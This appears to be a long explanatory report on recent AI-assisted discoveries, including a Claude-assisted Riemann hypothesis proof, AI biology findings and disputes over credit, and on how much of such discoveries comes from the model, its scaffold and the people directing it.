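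The remaining risk was an error in the checking software. Lean relies on its kernel, a small program that tests each logical step, so the communities used several checkers, some written independently in other programming languages. Formal proofs show that two of them, con-leche and con-ron, cannot accept an incorrect proof. The communities also ran the checks on an inert export of the proof, so malicious code in the original files could not interfere.

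Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, published a log of his checks. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), they covered five main theorems, including the generalized hypothesis for all Dirichlet functions but not for wider families. One checker took less than half an hour, whereas a person reading one line per second for eight hours a day would need about 600 days to read the files once.

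No human had done so by early December. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard said in International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that he was "super excited" but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI, and noted that nobody yet fully understood it. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has posted a draft explanation of the proof's methods. The certification does not show which steps are essential, which are new, or how many of the 17 million lines a better proof could omit. Clay had not decided whether to award the prize.

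### What Alpöge and Claude each contributed

Alpöge's note is the main evidence about who did what. He writes that he wanted to combine two quite different ideas from a simplified version of the problem, where he already had a short proof of a famous related theorem. He then looked for the corresponding situation with whole numbers. He says Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

He says the proof descends from an argument that Sergei Stepanov published in 1969. Stepanov worked with function fields, where polynomials take the place of whole numbers and the analogue of the Riemann hypothesis limits how many solutions certain equations can have. Stepanov's method is to construct a polynomial that is zero at every solution. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repeats, so there are at most 100 solutions. A zero can be repeated, as in (x − 3)¹⁰, which is zero ten times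 at 3. If the polynomial is zero ten times at every solution, there are at most ten solutions, because each accounts for ten of the 100 zeros.

This repetition, called multiplicity, makes the bound strong. Mathematicians detect it by differentiating, because a polynomial's derivative is also zero at a repeated zero. Whole numbers such as 12 have no obvious derivative, so Stepanov's argument does not carry over to them directly.

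The new proof instead uses a chain of theta lifts. Number theorists store arithmetic information in automorphic forms, which are highly symmetric functions. A theta lift is an established way to turn a form with one kind of symmetry into a form with another. According to Alpöge, each lift in the chain takes the place of one unit of multiplicity.

Claude suggested how long to make the chain of lifts. The proof has to control a sum that adds log p for every power of a prime p up to some limit X. For X = 10, the powers are 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8 and 9, and the sum is log 2,520, or about 7.8. The Riemann hypothesis is true if the sum always stays within roughly √X of X, and Claude proposed about √X lifts, which is about a thousand for a limit of a million.

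News reports differ on who found the chain. Freedom Bunker credits Claude, while Hindustan Times writes that Alpöge found it and Claude worked out its length. Alpöge says that ideas from the toy setting "led us" to examine chaining theta lifts, so only the length is clearly Claude's. He thinks the length will astonish mathematicians, but also asks what else it could have been. Stepanov's method commonly uses a multiplicity near the square root of the size of the number system, so the analogy suggests √X. Making a chain of that length work may have been harder, and Alpöge credits Claude's technical mastery for much of that work.

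He wrote all this before he understood the whole proof. He based his description of Claude's parts on a machine-written summary and warned that it "might make zero sense". Without the full record of prompts and replies, outsiders can't check the division of labour.

### A new connection, a long search or expert steering

In March, Tao said mathematicians were fairly sure that the Riemann hypothesis would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas, according to Understanding AI. In October, five weeks before the announcement, he said it needed something beyond current AI, and suggested that people and AI together might make further progress around 2050. That forecast was badly wrong, but his March remark may prove right, because using theta lifts in place of multiplicity looks like a new connection. Tao's first impression in November was that the proof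 used the full power of modern work on the Langlands program, which links number theory to automorphic forms. Héctor Pasten, a mathematician in Chile, said that a correct and understood proof would complete a partial dictionary between branches of mathematics, "something like a Rosetta Stone", according to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*.

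Zador, in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, prefers to compare Claude with Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching far more moves than a person could. He argues that Claude searched known mathematics in much the same way, across every field at once. To test the idea, he sorted the steps of five Lean proofs into 35 fields. The five were the Riemann proof, OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof and three that people had found, including that of Fermat's Last Theorem. The Riemann proof was the broadest, with steps spread over the equivalent of 12 fields, and 29% of the links between its steps joined different fields.

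Zador warns that he is not a mathematician and that software did all the sorting, relying largely on the names of files and theorems. It sorted Fermat's Last Theorem and Navier–Stokes more roughly than the rest. A bigger problem is that breadth fits both his explanation and its rival, because a new connection between fields would also produce many links between them. Finished proofs leave out the dead ends, so they are poor evidence of how anyone searched.

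In a news report that Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* reproduces, Steven Strogatz, a mathematician at Cornell, said that Alpöge had clearly played a central role in telling Claude which ideas to explore. He compared the pair to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse". An earlier attempt gives this view some support. In August, Anthropic reported that Claude had failed to resolve the hypothesis but had produced a new partial result about the zeta function as a by-product. Alpöge directed the successful attempt, but it came months later and may have used a better model, so comparing the two attempts doesn't show how much he contributed.

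These explanations are compatible. Alpöge describes expert steering towards an analogy, followed by technical work across fields he didn't know well. On the novelty scale used earlier, the proof is at least a new combination of known ideas. The chain of theta lifts might count as a new technique, but specialists can't say until they understand it.

Alpöge also acknowledges OpenAI's published work as a recent source. His timeline begins on 6 October, the day OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts, and he writes that he recognized one argument in the published work as Stepanov's method without multiplicity.

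### Masullo's draft

Hours after Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft of a different proof. Its author, Alessandro Masullo, had worked on it without AI for almost 12 years and had expected to need another year. He was aiming at a wider family of functions than Dirichlet's. Rzeczpospolita's *Pracował nad dowodem niemal 12 lat i planował jeszcze rok* reports that on page 522 he had left himself a note to state and prove the main theorems about where the zeros lie. About eight hours after posting the draft, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they found with the help of AI models. He took no position on whether the strategy was sound.

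Brian Conrad, Masullo's former doctoral adviser, called the proof credible and without major gaps. He also called it "frankly completely outrageous" that Alpöge had released a proof he didn't fully understand. Masullo said his draft was not fit for submission.

Masullo had shared his work privately with other mathematicians months earlier, so some of it could have reached Claude, but there is no public evidence that it did. Conrad said that Masullo avoided AI partly because he feared a model would use his ideas without giving credit, and that Masullo's approach is completely different from Alpöge and Claude's.

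## Biology findings credited to language models

Biologists need experiments to find out whether a hypothesis is true, whereas mathematicians can check a proof by reading it or running Lean. To test a model without waiting years for experiments, researchers can ask it a question whose answer a laboratory has found but not yet published. Google and a group of microbiologists reported such a test of Google's AI co-scientist in February 2025, and the system's first choice matched the unpublished answer. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had discovered an enzyme system. A biologist in Copenhagen replied that he had studied the system for four years and had shared his findings with Claude. Critics of both claims have asked how much of the answer the model had already received.

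### DNA that borrows a virus's tail

Bacteriophages, or phages, are viruses that infect bacteria. A typical phage has a protein shell called a capsid, which holds its DNA, and a tail, which attaches to a bacterium and passes the DNA inside. The tail largely determines which bacteria the phage can infect.

Some stretches of DNA in bacterial chromosomes spread by exploiting phages. One family, the capsid-forming phage-inducible chromosomal islands (cf-PICIs), makes its own capsids but no tails. José Penadés's group at Imperial College London had found the same cf-PICIs in different species of bacteria. This was puzzling because a given tail usually works on only a narrow range of bacteria.

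The group found the answer through years of experiments. Infected cells release capsids that contain the cf-PICI's DNA but have no tails. Outside the cell, these capsids can attach to tails from other phages, including phages that infect other species. The resulting particle then injects its DNA into whatever bacterium the tail can attach to.

Google's co-scientist runs several agents based on its Gemini 2.0 model. Some search the literature and propose hypotheses, and others criticize them. The system then compares the hypotheses in pairs in a tournament and rewrites the strongest for further rounds. Before publishing their result, the microbiologists gave the system a short background document, some earlier papers, and the question of how cf-PICIs spread across species.

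Two days later it gave them five ranked hypotheses. The top one, that cf-PICIs widen their range by using tails from many kinds of phage, matched the group's result. Penadés told the BBC that the other four also made sense, and that his group had started work on one it had never considered. He was surprised enough to ask Google whether it had access to his computer, and Google said it did not.

### The group's 2023 paper

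In March 2025, Michael Le Page reported in *New Scientist* that the material given to the system included a 2023 paper by Penadés's group, *A widespread family of phage-inducible chromosomal islands only steals bacteriophage tails to spread in nature*.

That paper contained much of the answer. It established that cf-PICIs take their tails from phages, and microbiologists already knew that tails determine which bacteria a phage can enter. The question included the fact that cf-PICIs occur in many species. These three facts readily suggest that cf-PICIs use tails from many different phages.

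The 2023 paper did not take that step. According to Le Page, the group thought at the time that cf-PICIs could get tails only from phages infecting the same cell, and later discovered that they could also pick up loose tails outside the cell. Le Page suggested that the system may have found the right answer because it missed this apparent limitation. Penadés agreed that the necessary information was available, telling Le Page that "everything was already published, but in different bits" and that the system had put them together.

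The hypothesis therefore combines known results, the most important of which was supplied in the prompt. It is more than retrieval, since the researchers had not drawn the conclusion when they wrote the paper. But headlines that compared the system's two days with the researchers' years were misleading, because the researchers had spent much of those years testing the idea in the laboratory, which the system did not do.

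The people who wrote the question and chose the background papers already knew the answer. They may have unintentionally included the most useful paper and left out others that supported different answers. In a stricter test, someone who did not know the result would have prepared the material.

### Claude's search for new enzymes

Anthropic's finding came from its new biology laboratory. In *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* (2026), the company wrote that Claude made the discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The search concerned reverse transcriptases, which are enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Bacteria often use them to defend themselves against viruses.

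*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Anthropic's scientists asked agents running Claude Mythos 5 to find new reverse transcriptase systems in a database of 1.9 billion clusters of similar proteins. The agents worked for 21.5 hours without human input, in 949 sessions. For each task, one agent planned and did the work and another reviewed it. The agents found about 200,000 clusters of reverse transcriptases, scored 3,564 families of possible partner proteins, and sent people 19 reports.

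The brief told the agents to look for undescribed partner genes beside the enzymes but did not mention repeated DNA, according to SMARTmania's *Claude prošel miliardy genetických záznamů a našel ve virech něco*. A supervising agent sent another agent to check a stretch of phage DNA just before the genes of an unusual group of reverse transcriptases. The second agent read the stretch as a string of letters and noted that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". It counted the repeats, measured the gaps between them, compared them with known systems and the literature, and wrote a report.

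Anthropic named the system array-associated reverse transcriptases, or ART. It has the reverse transcriptase, a partner gene next to it, and an array of 3 to 21 copies of a short repeat. The array resembles those in CRISPR, a bacterial defence that scientists have turned into a gene-editing tool. In CRISPR, the cell copies an array into short RNAs, which guide a cutting enzyme to matching DNA. But ART's repeats are 120 to 220 letters apart, compared with about 30 in CRISPR, and ART lacks the *cas* genes that accompany CRISPR arrays.

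Earlier studies had already identified the enzyme, and Anthropic claimed only that Claude appeared to be the first to recognize the array and the partner protein, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*. Looking for unknown genes beside a known enzyme is also a familiar method. On the novelty scale used earlier, the search counts as applying known techniques to new material. Claude's most independent step was noticing a kind of pattern that the brief had not mentioned.

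### What the laboratory tested

Anthropic's scientists ran the experiments themselves. Constantin reports that they found the array produces distinct short RNAs. In published data from a phage that infects *Staphylococcus* bacteria, these RNAs made up to 8% of the phage's RNA fifteen minutes after infection. The team had not shown that the enzyme is active or that it acts on these RNAs, and its preprint had not been peer reviewed.

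There is good evidence that the array exists and that cells use it to make RNA, but nobody knows what ART does. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, nevertheless wrote on X that it might be a new gene-editing mechanism. He was more careful at the UN Security Council, where he called the finding "preliminary", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. Aaron Engelhart, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, said the results deserved further study but pointed out that they do not demonstrate gene editing. Scripps News reported his comments in *Anthropic's ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, which is based on CNN's interviews.

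### Mestre's four years of work

Days after the announcement, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a recent doctoral graduate of the University of Copenhagen, said his unpublished research described the same system. His team had been sharing its research with Claude, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

Biologist Mario Rodríguez Mestre says he first found the enzymes in 2022 and that his group identified the associated RNAs more than a year before Anthropic's announcement, according to The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, which relays The New York Times. He had worked with Anthropic's models for three years and uploaded drafts of his thesis and manuscripts about the enzymes. His group had also analysed the data from a 2022 experiment that Anthropic says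 its AI found on its own.

If Mestre's account is right, his unpublished work is prior art, and Claude was not the first to find ART. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier published description, which does not contradict him. Dated drafts could show how much of the system he had described and when.

Claude could have come second without copying. The shared data are weak evidence of copying, because both groups could have found them independently, and there may be few measurements of RNA from phages that carry ART. Amodei also said that a team at Stanford had independently described a comparable but distinct system, which suggests that other researchers were studying similar systems. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, told CNN that different groups often reach the same result.

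Mestre told CNN that he could not show that Anthropic had taken his work. He said that information related to his research might have reached the model through training, but he considered it more plausible that the search had involved more existing knowledge and human direction than Anthropic's references to autonomy suggested.

Anthropic's team had the expertise to give such direction. Finkelstein noted that four of the preprint's six authors are senior molecular biologists and that its lead author, Peter Yoon, had worked in the laboratory of the CRISPR pioneer Jennifer Doudna. The team chose a productive family of enzymes and told Claude to look at neighbouring genes. But the team's instructions apparently did not mention the repeats, so they do not explain how Claude noticed the repeats.

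### Whether his drafts could have reached Mythos 5

According to The Insider, Anthropic said that Claude had not trained on users' conversations. It also said that the company's molecular biology team had no access to them, which addresses the possibility that somebody opened Mestre's chats.

Anthropic's denial that it trained on user transcripts is too broad if it applies to every Claude model. In August 2025 Anthropic changed its consumer terms so that it could train on new and resumed chats from users who allowed it, and its system card for Claude Opus 4.5 lists data from such users among the model's training sources. Anthropic may have meant only the model that ran the search. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* gives a narrower denial, that "its model" was not trained on user transcripts, and adds that there is no established evidence that Anthropic used Mestre's work.

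Mythos 5 came out in June 2026, well after Mestre says his group had found the RNAs, so some of his drafts could have existed while Anthropic was still training the model. A draft could have entered the training data directly only if his account permitted training and Anthropic's denial is wrong about Mythos 5. The draft's contents could also have reached Mythos 5 indirectly, if an earlier Claude model trained on the draft and then wrote synthetic examples for Mythos 5. A denial that covers only transcripts would not rule this out.

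Even then, models memorize text much more readily when it is repeated many times in their training data, and a thesis draft in one person's account would normally be rare. On the public evidence, it is therefore possible but not likely that Mestre's findings reached Mythos 5. Outsiders cannot check Anthropic's denial, just as they cannot check OpenAI's answer to Thom about his conversations on group theory.

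### Records that would show where an answer came from

An answer can come from the model's training data, from documents in its prompt or search results, or from something a user said in conversation, and each of these sources leaves different records.

The prompt is the easiest source to check. The list of papers supplied to the co-scientist was enough to identify the main source. For Claude, Anthropic could publish the full brief and a timestamped record of every file and web page the agents opened, including in earlier runs that found nothing. According to Constantin, the agent searched the literature after it saw the repeats. If the complete record confirms that no agent had opened a description of the repeats before then, the observation did not come from a document in that run.

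That record could not rule out training data, because recall from training leaves no search entry. To rule it out, Anthropic would need to search the data from every stage of Mythos 5's training for Mestre's text, and do the same for any model that wrote synthetic examples for it. Outsiders could also test Mythos 5 by asking what lies next to this group of enzymes, without giving it web access or any DNA. A detailed description of the array would suggest that it had learned about ART in training, provided that its training ended before Anthropic's announcement. Failure to describe the array would be weaker evidence that it had not, as in the Kalamang tests.

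If Mestre had told Claude about the repeats and Claude had later given him the idea back, his chat history would show it. His words could have helped Anthropic's team only if they had entered training or if an employee or agent had opened his stored chats. His account's training setting and the list of conversations used to train Mythos 5 would test the first possibility, and access logs would test the second. Mestre could release a dated export of his chats to show what he had told Claude.

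The wording of Mestre's drafts might also help show whether Anthropic's agents copied his work. Two groups that study the same phage will count the same repeats, so matching counts are weak evidence of copying. Copying would be much more likely if the agents had repeated a mistake from one of his drafts or an arbitrary choice of his, such as an unusual rule for grouping the enzymes.

Researchers could test whether Claude needed Mestre's drafts by giving the same stretch of DNA to models from companies whose products he had not used, all trained before Anthropic's announcement. If those models also found the repeats without a hint, there would be little reason to think that Claude had needed the drafts.

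## How much of a discovery belongs to the model and how much to its scaffold

Most of the systems in the earlier cases combined a language model with software that ran it many times, a way to check its output, and people who set the task. Researchers disagree about which part deserves the credit when such a system finds something new.

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, argues that language models can generate plausible ideas but can't reliably check their own work. In the systems he recommends, the model proposes ideas and an external verifier removes the errors. A rival view is that a capable model makes the discovery and the scaffold only gives it time and a place to keep notes. Adamczewski (2026) leans this way in *OEIS Open*, suggesting that models may do better with a few basic tools and the freedom to decide how to work. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026),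 in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, put more weight on what people supply, such as the framing of the problem and the hints in the prompt, which would mean that the credit belongs to the whole system.

### Guessing, checking and keeping progress

A short calculation helps to separate these contributions. Suppose a model makes N independent proposals, each correct with probability p, and a verifier checks them all without error. The chance that at least one is correct is 1 − (1 − p)^N. For 100,000 proposals:

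- If p is 1 in 10,000, the chance of success is about 99.995%.
- If p is 1 in a billion, the chance is about 1 in 10,000.

With the better proposer, about ten of the 100,000 proposals are correct. Without a verifier, someone picking one at random would be wrong 9,999 times out of 10,000. The verifier makes success almost certain, although it contributes nothing to the proposals themselves. With the worse proposer, the same verifier usually doesn't help because none of the proposals is correct. The chance of success would rise to about 63% with either a billion attempts or the same number of attempts by a model whose proposals were correct 10,000 times as often.

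Kambhampati is right that a verifier can make an unreliable model useful, but that doesn't mean the model contributes little. No one can divide the credit between them into percentages, because removing either one leaves almost nothing of the discovery.

Real verifiers also make mistakes. If the verifier in the first example accepted one wrong proposal in every 1,000, it would pass about 100 wrong answers along with the ten right ones. Lean proofs and matrix multiplication schemes mostly avoid this problem because a computer can check them exactly. AI judges of ordinary proofs do much worse. Liu reports that OSVerify, his group's checking agent, was tested with a deliberately weak model on solutions to the First Proof problems. When allowed to reject at most 5% of the valid solutions, it caught 58% of the invalid ones. A vote among 16 of the model's own verdicts caught only 36%.

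The formula assumes that every attempt starts from scratch, but an evolutionary search builds on earlier attempts. Suppose a discovery needs three improvements, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing in a proposal once the previous one is in place. The chance of getting all three in one proposal is 1 in a billion, but a loop that keeps each improvement needs only about 3,000 proposals on average.

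This works only if the score rises with each improvement. In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) say that FunSearch works best when the score measures how good an answer is, not just whether it is right. They put theorem proving outside its scope because they didn't know how to score proof attempts informatively enough.

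### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve with parts changed or removed

FunSearch's developers described their model much as Kambhampati would, as "a source of diverse (syntactically correct) programs with occasionally interesting ideas". They sampled it about a million times. The cap set problem with eight features has a search space of around 3^1,600 possibilities, so blind guessing would have failed even with a perfect verifier.

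Part of the help came from code that people had written around the function the model was changing. Romera-Paredes and colleagues found that starting from such a skeleton tended to improve results significantly. In the cap set search, the skeleton also prevented bad priorities from producing an invalid collection. Showing the model two earlier programs in each prompt worked better than showing it one, with diminishing returns beyond two.

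The exact choice of model mattered less, provided it had trained on enough code. The team used Codey, a fast Google model, rather than a slower and better one, and compared it with StarCoder, an open model. Both are language models, so although the result seems to favour the search over the model, it doesn't show how the search would do without one. Older evolutionary methods make random changes from a list that people have to design for each problem. Romera-Paredes and colleagues argue that a language model makes better suggestions because it has learned common patterns from human code. If so, some of the credit belongs to the programmers who wrote that code.

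Only four of 140 runs found the record cap set, so repetition mattered a great deal. At that rate, ten runs would have had about a 25% chance of finding it. On the related problem that led to the better lower bound for cap sets, every run beat the previous record, but people made the largest difference. The search alone raised the bound from 2.2180 to 2.2184. It reached 2.2202 after the researchers restricted the search to symmetric solutions, and that step accounted for about four-fifths of the total increase.

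DeepMind tested AlphaEvolve with one component removed at a time, including the evolutionary loop and the larger language model, on matrix multiplication and the problem of how many equal spheres can touch a central one. It reported that each component contributed significantly. *CodeEvolve* describes a similar test of its own system on AlphaEvolve's problems, with a fairly small open model. The full system did better on average than a plain evolutionary loop, and better than prompting the model repeatedly with the same starting program. When packing 26 circles into a square, the plain loop needed more than twice as many evaluations to match the full system.

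Both teams were assessing systems they had built. Developers usually tune a system with all its parts in place, so removing a part is likely to lower performance even if a simpler design, tuned with equal care, would do as well.

### Evolution against repeated sampling

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Importance of Evolutionary Search in Automated Heuristic Design*, tested whether a model needs a search at all. They compared four evolutionary methods on four sets of problems, which included packing items into bins and finding a short route through 100 places. They used nine models and ran each experiment five times. The methods included FunSearch and a minimal loop of their own, which shows the model the best program so far, asks for another, and keeps whichever scores higher.

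GPT-3.5 also wrote new programs repeatedly from the same prompt, with no feedback. Even after 100,000 queries, its programs were far from the best known results, and its best ones hardly improved as the number of queries grew. The minimal loop did better on average with 500 queries than GPT-3.5 alone did with at least ten times as many, so for these problems and this model, keeping progress between attempts helped far more than making extra attempts.

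Gideoni and colleagues reached a different conclusion in 2026 with a much stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems and gave each method $20 per problem. Because AlphaEvolve is not public, they ran ShinkaEvolve, a similar open system, on models from the same Gemini family and gave it the same short prompts. One simple alternative takes independent samples and keeps the best. The other generates programs in batches and shows the model earlier programs that ran, chosen at random regardless of score.

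Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and batch sampling did so on six. Batch sampling also matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on four. These are the results for four of the problems:

| Problem | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent samples | Batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total radius of 26 circles in a square (higher is better) | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
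| Spheres touching a central sphere in 11 dimensions (higher) | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Sums and differences of sets (higher) | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| An uncertainty inequality (lower) | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |

AlphaEvolve kept a large lead on the sphere problem, where models tend to build an arrangement from scratch instead of extending a known one. ShinkaEvolve also uses evolution but did worse than either simple method, so evolution alone can't explain the lead. AlphaEvolve probably had a larger budget and more expert knowledge in its setup. Gideoni and colleagues could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, so small differences in the table mean little.

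The newer model probably explains much of the disagreement with Zhang and colleagues. A strong model can propose a whole program that searches through numbers, so its p in the calculation is high enough for a modest number of separate attempts to succeed. GPT-3.5 wrote short rules for choosing the next step and needed the outer loop to improve them.

### When the way people pose the problem matters most

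All the methods in the table reached the same value for the uncertainty inequality, a problem about functions and their Fourier transforms. AlphaEvolve had improved the previous best from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then reformulated the problem so that it was easier to optimize and allowed a larger class of functions. With this change, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods reached 0.3482 on the same $20 budget. The human reformulation therefore produced an additional gain about twenty times as large as AlphaEvolve's.

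Hints in the prompt can also affect results. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for the circle problem suggests placing circles at the corners and edges, mixing sizes, and using particular optimization software. The system found its best published result in all three runs with these hints, and in one of three with a minimal prompt. A team that gives its own system the detailed prompt and a rival the short one could easily credit its search method for an improvement that came from expert advice in the prompt.

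These experiments are the best support for crediting the whole system. Once several search methods reach the same limit, improving the search further gains little, while a better formulation can raise the limit. Finding a better formulation can take a lot of work. The experts described in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* often discovered important details of what they wanted from AlphaEvolve only after seeing early results. But a better formulation still needs something that can exploit it, and the new version of the inequality still had to be solved.

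### OEIS Open and the value of extra features

The On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS) is a public database of number sequences, many with conjectures attached. Adamczewski used 492 of these conjectures to test what a plain scaffold could do. The scaffold let a model run commands, edit files, use Lean and mathematical software, and see its remaining budget. The model had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean for at most $50.

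Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 147 conjectures, or 30%, while GPT-5.5 resolved 26% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 22%. AlphaProof Nexus, the system that Tsoukalas and colleagues also ran on Erdős problems, had resolved 44 of the same conjectures at a similar cost per success. Its much more elaborate scaffold kept a population of partly finished proofs, had models rank them, and could call AlphaProof to fill gaps.

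This is a striking result for a simple scaffold, but the comparison doesn't isolate the scaffold's effect, because the models also differed. AlphaProof Nexus used Gemini 3.1 Pro, which came out two months before GPT-5.5 and three before Claude Opus 4.8. Better evidence comes from Tsoukalas and colleagues themselves, who, according to Gideoni and colleagues, found that a very simple evolutionary system was competitive with an AlphaEvolve-based one at proving open theorems, even with hundreds of dollars to spend on each experiment.

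Adamczewski ran a proper comparison of scaffolds on 100 of the conjectures, chosen at random, with $200 for each. One version of the scaffold added helper agents, lasting memory and a to-do list. Another gave the model 476,000 mathematics papers. Neither changed the results. With only 100 conjectures, the test could miss an effect of a few percentage points, but it rules out a large one for this kind of problem.

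The problems themselves suggest why. Most had probably received little attention, and for 47% of them the encyclopedia listed no references for the sequence, so there may have been few relevant papers to find. Many also have short solutions. In 2025 A. Chironov considered numbers whose prime factors all end in the same digit, such as 39 = 3 × 13. He conjectured that 150 of them form an evenly spaced sequence with a gap of at most 2,025. A Claude model disproved this for about $4:

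1. Take two primes with different last digits whose product is at most 150, such as 11 and 13. If neither divides the gap, one of the 150 numbers must be divisible by both, which isn't allowed. So at least one prime in every such pair divides the gap.
2. If 7 did not divide the gap, then 2, 3, 5, 11 and 13 all would, because each forms such a pair with 7. Their product is 4,290, which is too large. Similar arguments show that 2, 3 and 5 must divide the gap.
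3. The gap is therefore divisible by 2, 3, 5, 7 and either 11 or 13, which makes it at least 2,310.

A model can keep track of an argument like this without lasting memory or helpers. And the plain scaffold already included the most useful tool, Lean, which let the model test its proof and correct it. Adamczewski's result shows that extra features didn't improve on that scaffold, but not what the same models would do without Lean.

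The verification in this test also has a weakness, because Google's Gemini had translated the conjectures into Lean and Adamczewski didn't recheck the translations. One success concerned Neil Sloane's 2016 conjecture that a sequence is the same, apart from a shift, as one shown in a published figure. The Lean version apparently defined the figure's sequence as a copy of the first, so the proof was immediate.

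### Two scores on ARC-AGI-3

GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle-like games that come without instructions, depended heavily on its scaffold. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, tested Astra in two scaffolds and published both scores on 3 September 2026 in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra scored 62.7% in the foundation's standard scaffold, which is the same for every company's models, and 99.9% in one that used OpenAI's own features for managing context, the material available to the model at each step.

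When the benchmark came out in March, the best score by any leading model was about 0.5%. The rise from there to 62.7% is mostly evidence of better models, because the foundation uses the standard scaffold for like-for-like comparisons. The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, is therefore fair only about the last 37 points. OpenAI's features may also work well only with a model as capable as Astra, and running an older model with them would test this.

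Liu defines a scaffold as a system for managing context that should give the model everything useful at each step and nothing misleading. He argues that scaffolds matter at least when a task is too long for the model's context or when irrelevant material distracts the model. That would explain the difference from OEIS Open, because a player in an unfamiliar game has to remember what dozens of earlier moves revealed about the rules, while a short proof requires little memory.

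### Liu's agents and the same problems without them

Liu's notes include several research problems that a model failed to solve alone but that his group's agents solved:

| Problem | Model alone | With the group's agents |
|---|---|---|
| A question about algebraic groups | GPT-5.5 Pro gave a wrong proof | Correct proof in 44 minutes with GPT-5.5 |
| The zeros of certain polynomials from combinatorics | GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra did not finish | Counterexample in about 5 hours with GPT-5.6 Sol |
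| Tangent classes of matroids (abstract models of dependence) | GPT-5.5 Pro made no progress | Solution in about 5 days, mainly with GPT-5.5 |
| A new proof of the Hartshorne conjecture | GPT-6 Astra failed even with expert guidance | Proof in about 20 hours with GPT-6 Astra |

The simplest agent, Rethlas, has one copy of the model write a proof and another check it. The checker sees the finished proof but none of the reasoning behind it, so the writer's mistakes are less likely to mislead it. They repeat this until the checker finds no errors or gaps. Rethlas failed three times on the matroid problem. A larger system called Danus then divided the work among seven agents, which shared a growing collection of checked facts. It established 3,157 facts, and the final proof needed 499 of them.

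These cases suggest that a scaffold can help a model with work too long for a single attempt. They can't show how often it helps, because Liu selected the cases, his group built the agents, and he says his notes are biased. Danus also had more resources than the models alone, which ran in a chat window. It worked for about 50 hours, used Claude Opus 4.8 to plan, and consulted GPT-5.5 Pro 13 times. Some of the gain may have come from the extra computing or from combining models.

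Selecting scaffolds by their scores can overstate how well they work, even on an ordinary benchmark. Gideoni and colleagues tested systems that design scaffolds automatically, choosing the best on questions from the 2024 AIME. The chosen scaffolds' accuracy fell by more than 10% on the 2025 contest, while the accuracy of taking the model's most common answer fell by only about 5%. The 2025 questions were probably harder, but the search had also favoured scaffolds that scored well by chance on the 2024 questions.

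Zámečník, Kripner and colleagues (2026), in *Bolzano*, offer a much larger sample of about 3,800 open problems taken from research papers. Their system, which had one prover and a verifier in these experiments, attempted the problems with no human guidance on individual ones. They estimate that it solved about 200, although they count only four as carefully checked and confirmed by the papers' authors. They acknowledge that they didn't test the models alone on the same problems. *Bolzano* therefore shows that a model and scaffold together can produce new results, but not how much the scaffold added.

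Comparisons with better controls suggest that how much a scaffold contributes depends on the model. On the 2026 olympiad, the AutoFyn scaffold helped a weaker open model far more than it helped GPT-5.6 Sol. In First Proof's second round, UCLA's scaffold passed no more problems than GPT-5.5 Pro alone, at 41 times the cost. Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models the same scaffold and budget in FrontierMath Erdős, and only GPT-6 Astra solved anything, so the scaffold can't account for the difference between the models.

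Better models also make parts of a scaffold unnecessary. When Liu's group rebuilt Danus for Astra and renamed it Pharos, they removed several components that had compensated for weaker models but kept the shared collection of facts and the separate checker. Each agent now spends an hour or two on a hard step, whereas Danus's agents spent about ten minutes on an easy one.

### What people add to a run

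Few teams repeat a successful run without human help, so people's contribution is especially hard to measure. Alpöge's account of steering Claude towards a proof of the Riemann hypothesis includes no such comparison. Liu reports one for the Hartshorne proof. Pharos took 19 hours 57 minutes without help and 11 hours 38 minutes when experts gave it hints at the start. It found the same proof both times, so the hints weren't necessary. They saved time, but with only one run of each kind, some of the difference could be chance.

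In another case, the mathematicians Alec Shelley and Henry Bosch were using the agent Pharos on two problems, one about networks of shortest paths and one about a kind of billiards. Bosch suggested that both might fit a common framework, and within an hour Pharos had found a definition that covered them. Shelley and Bosch say that Claude Fable 5.1 alone had failed to find one, but Pharos would not have searched for one without Bosch's suggestion.

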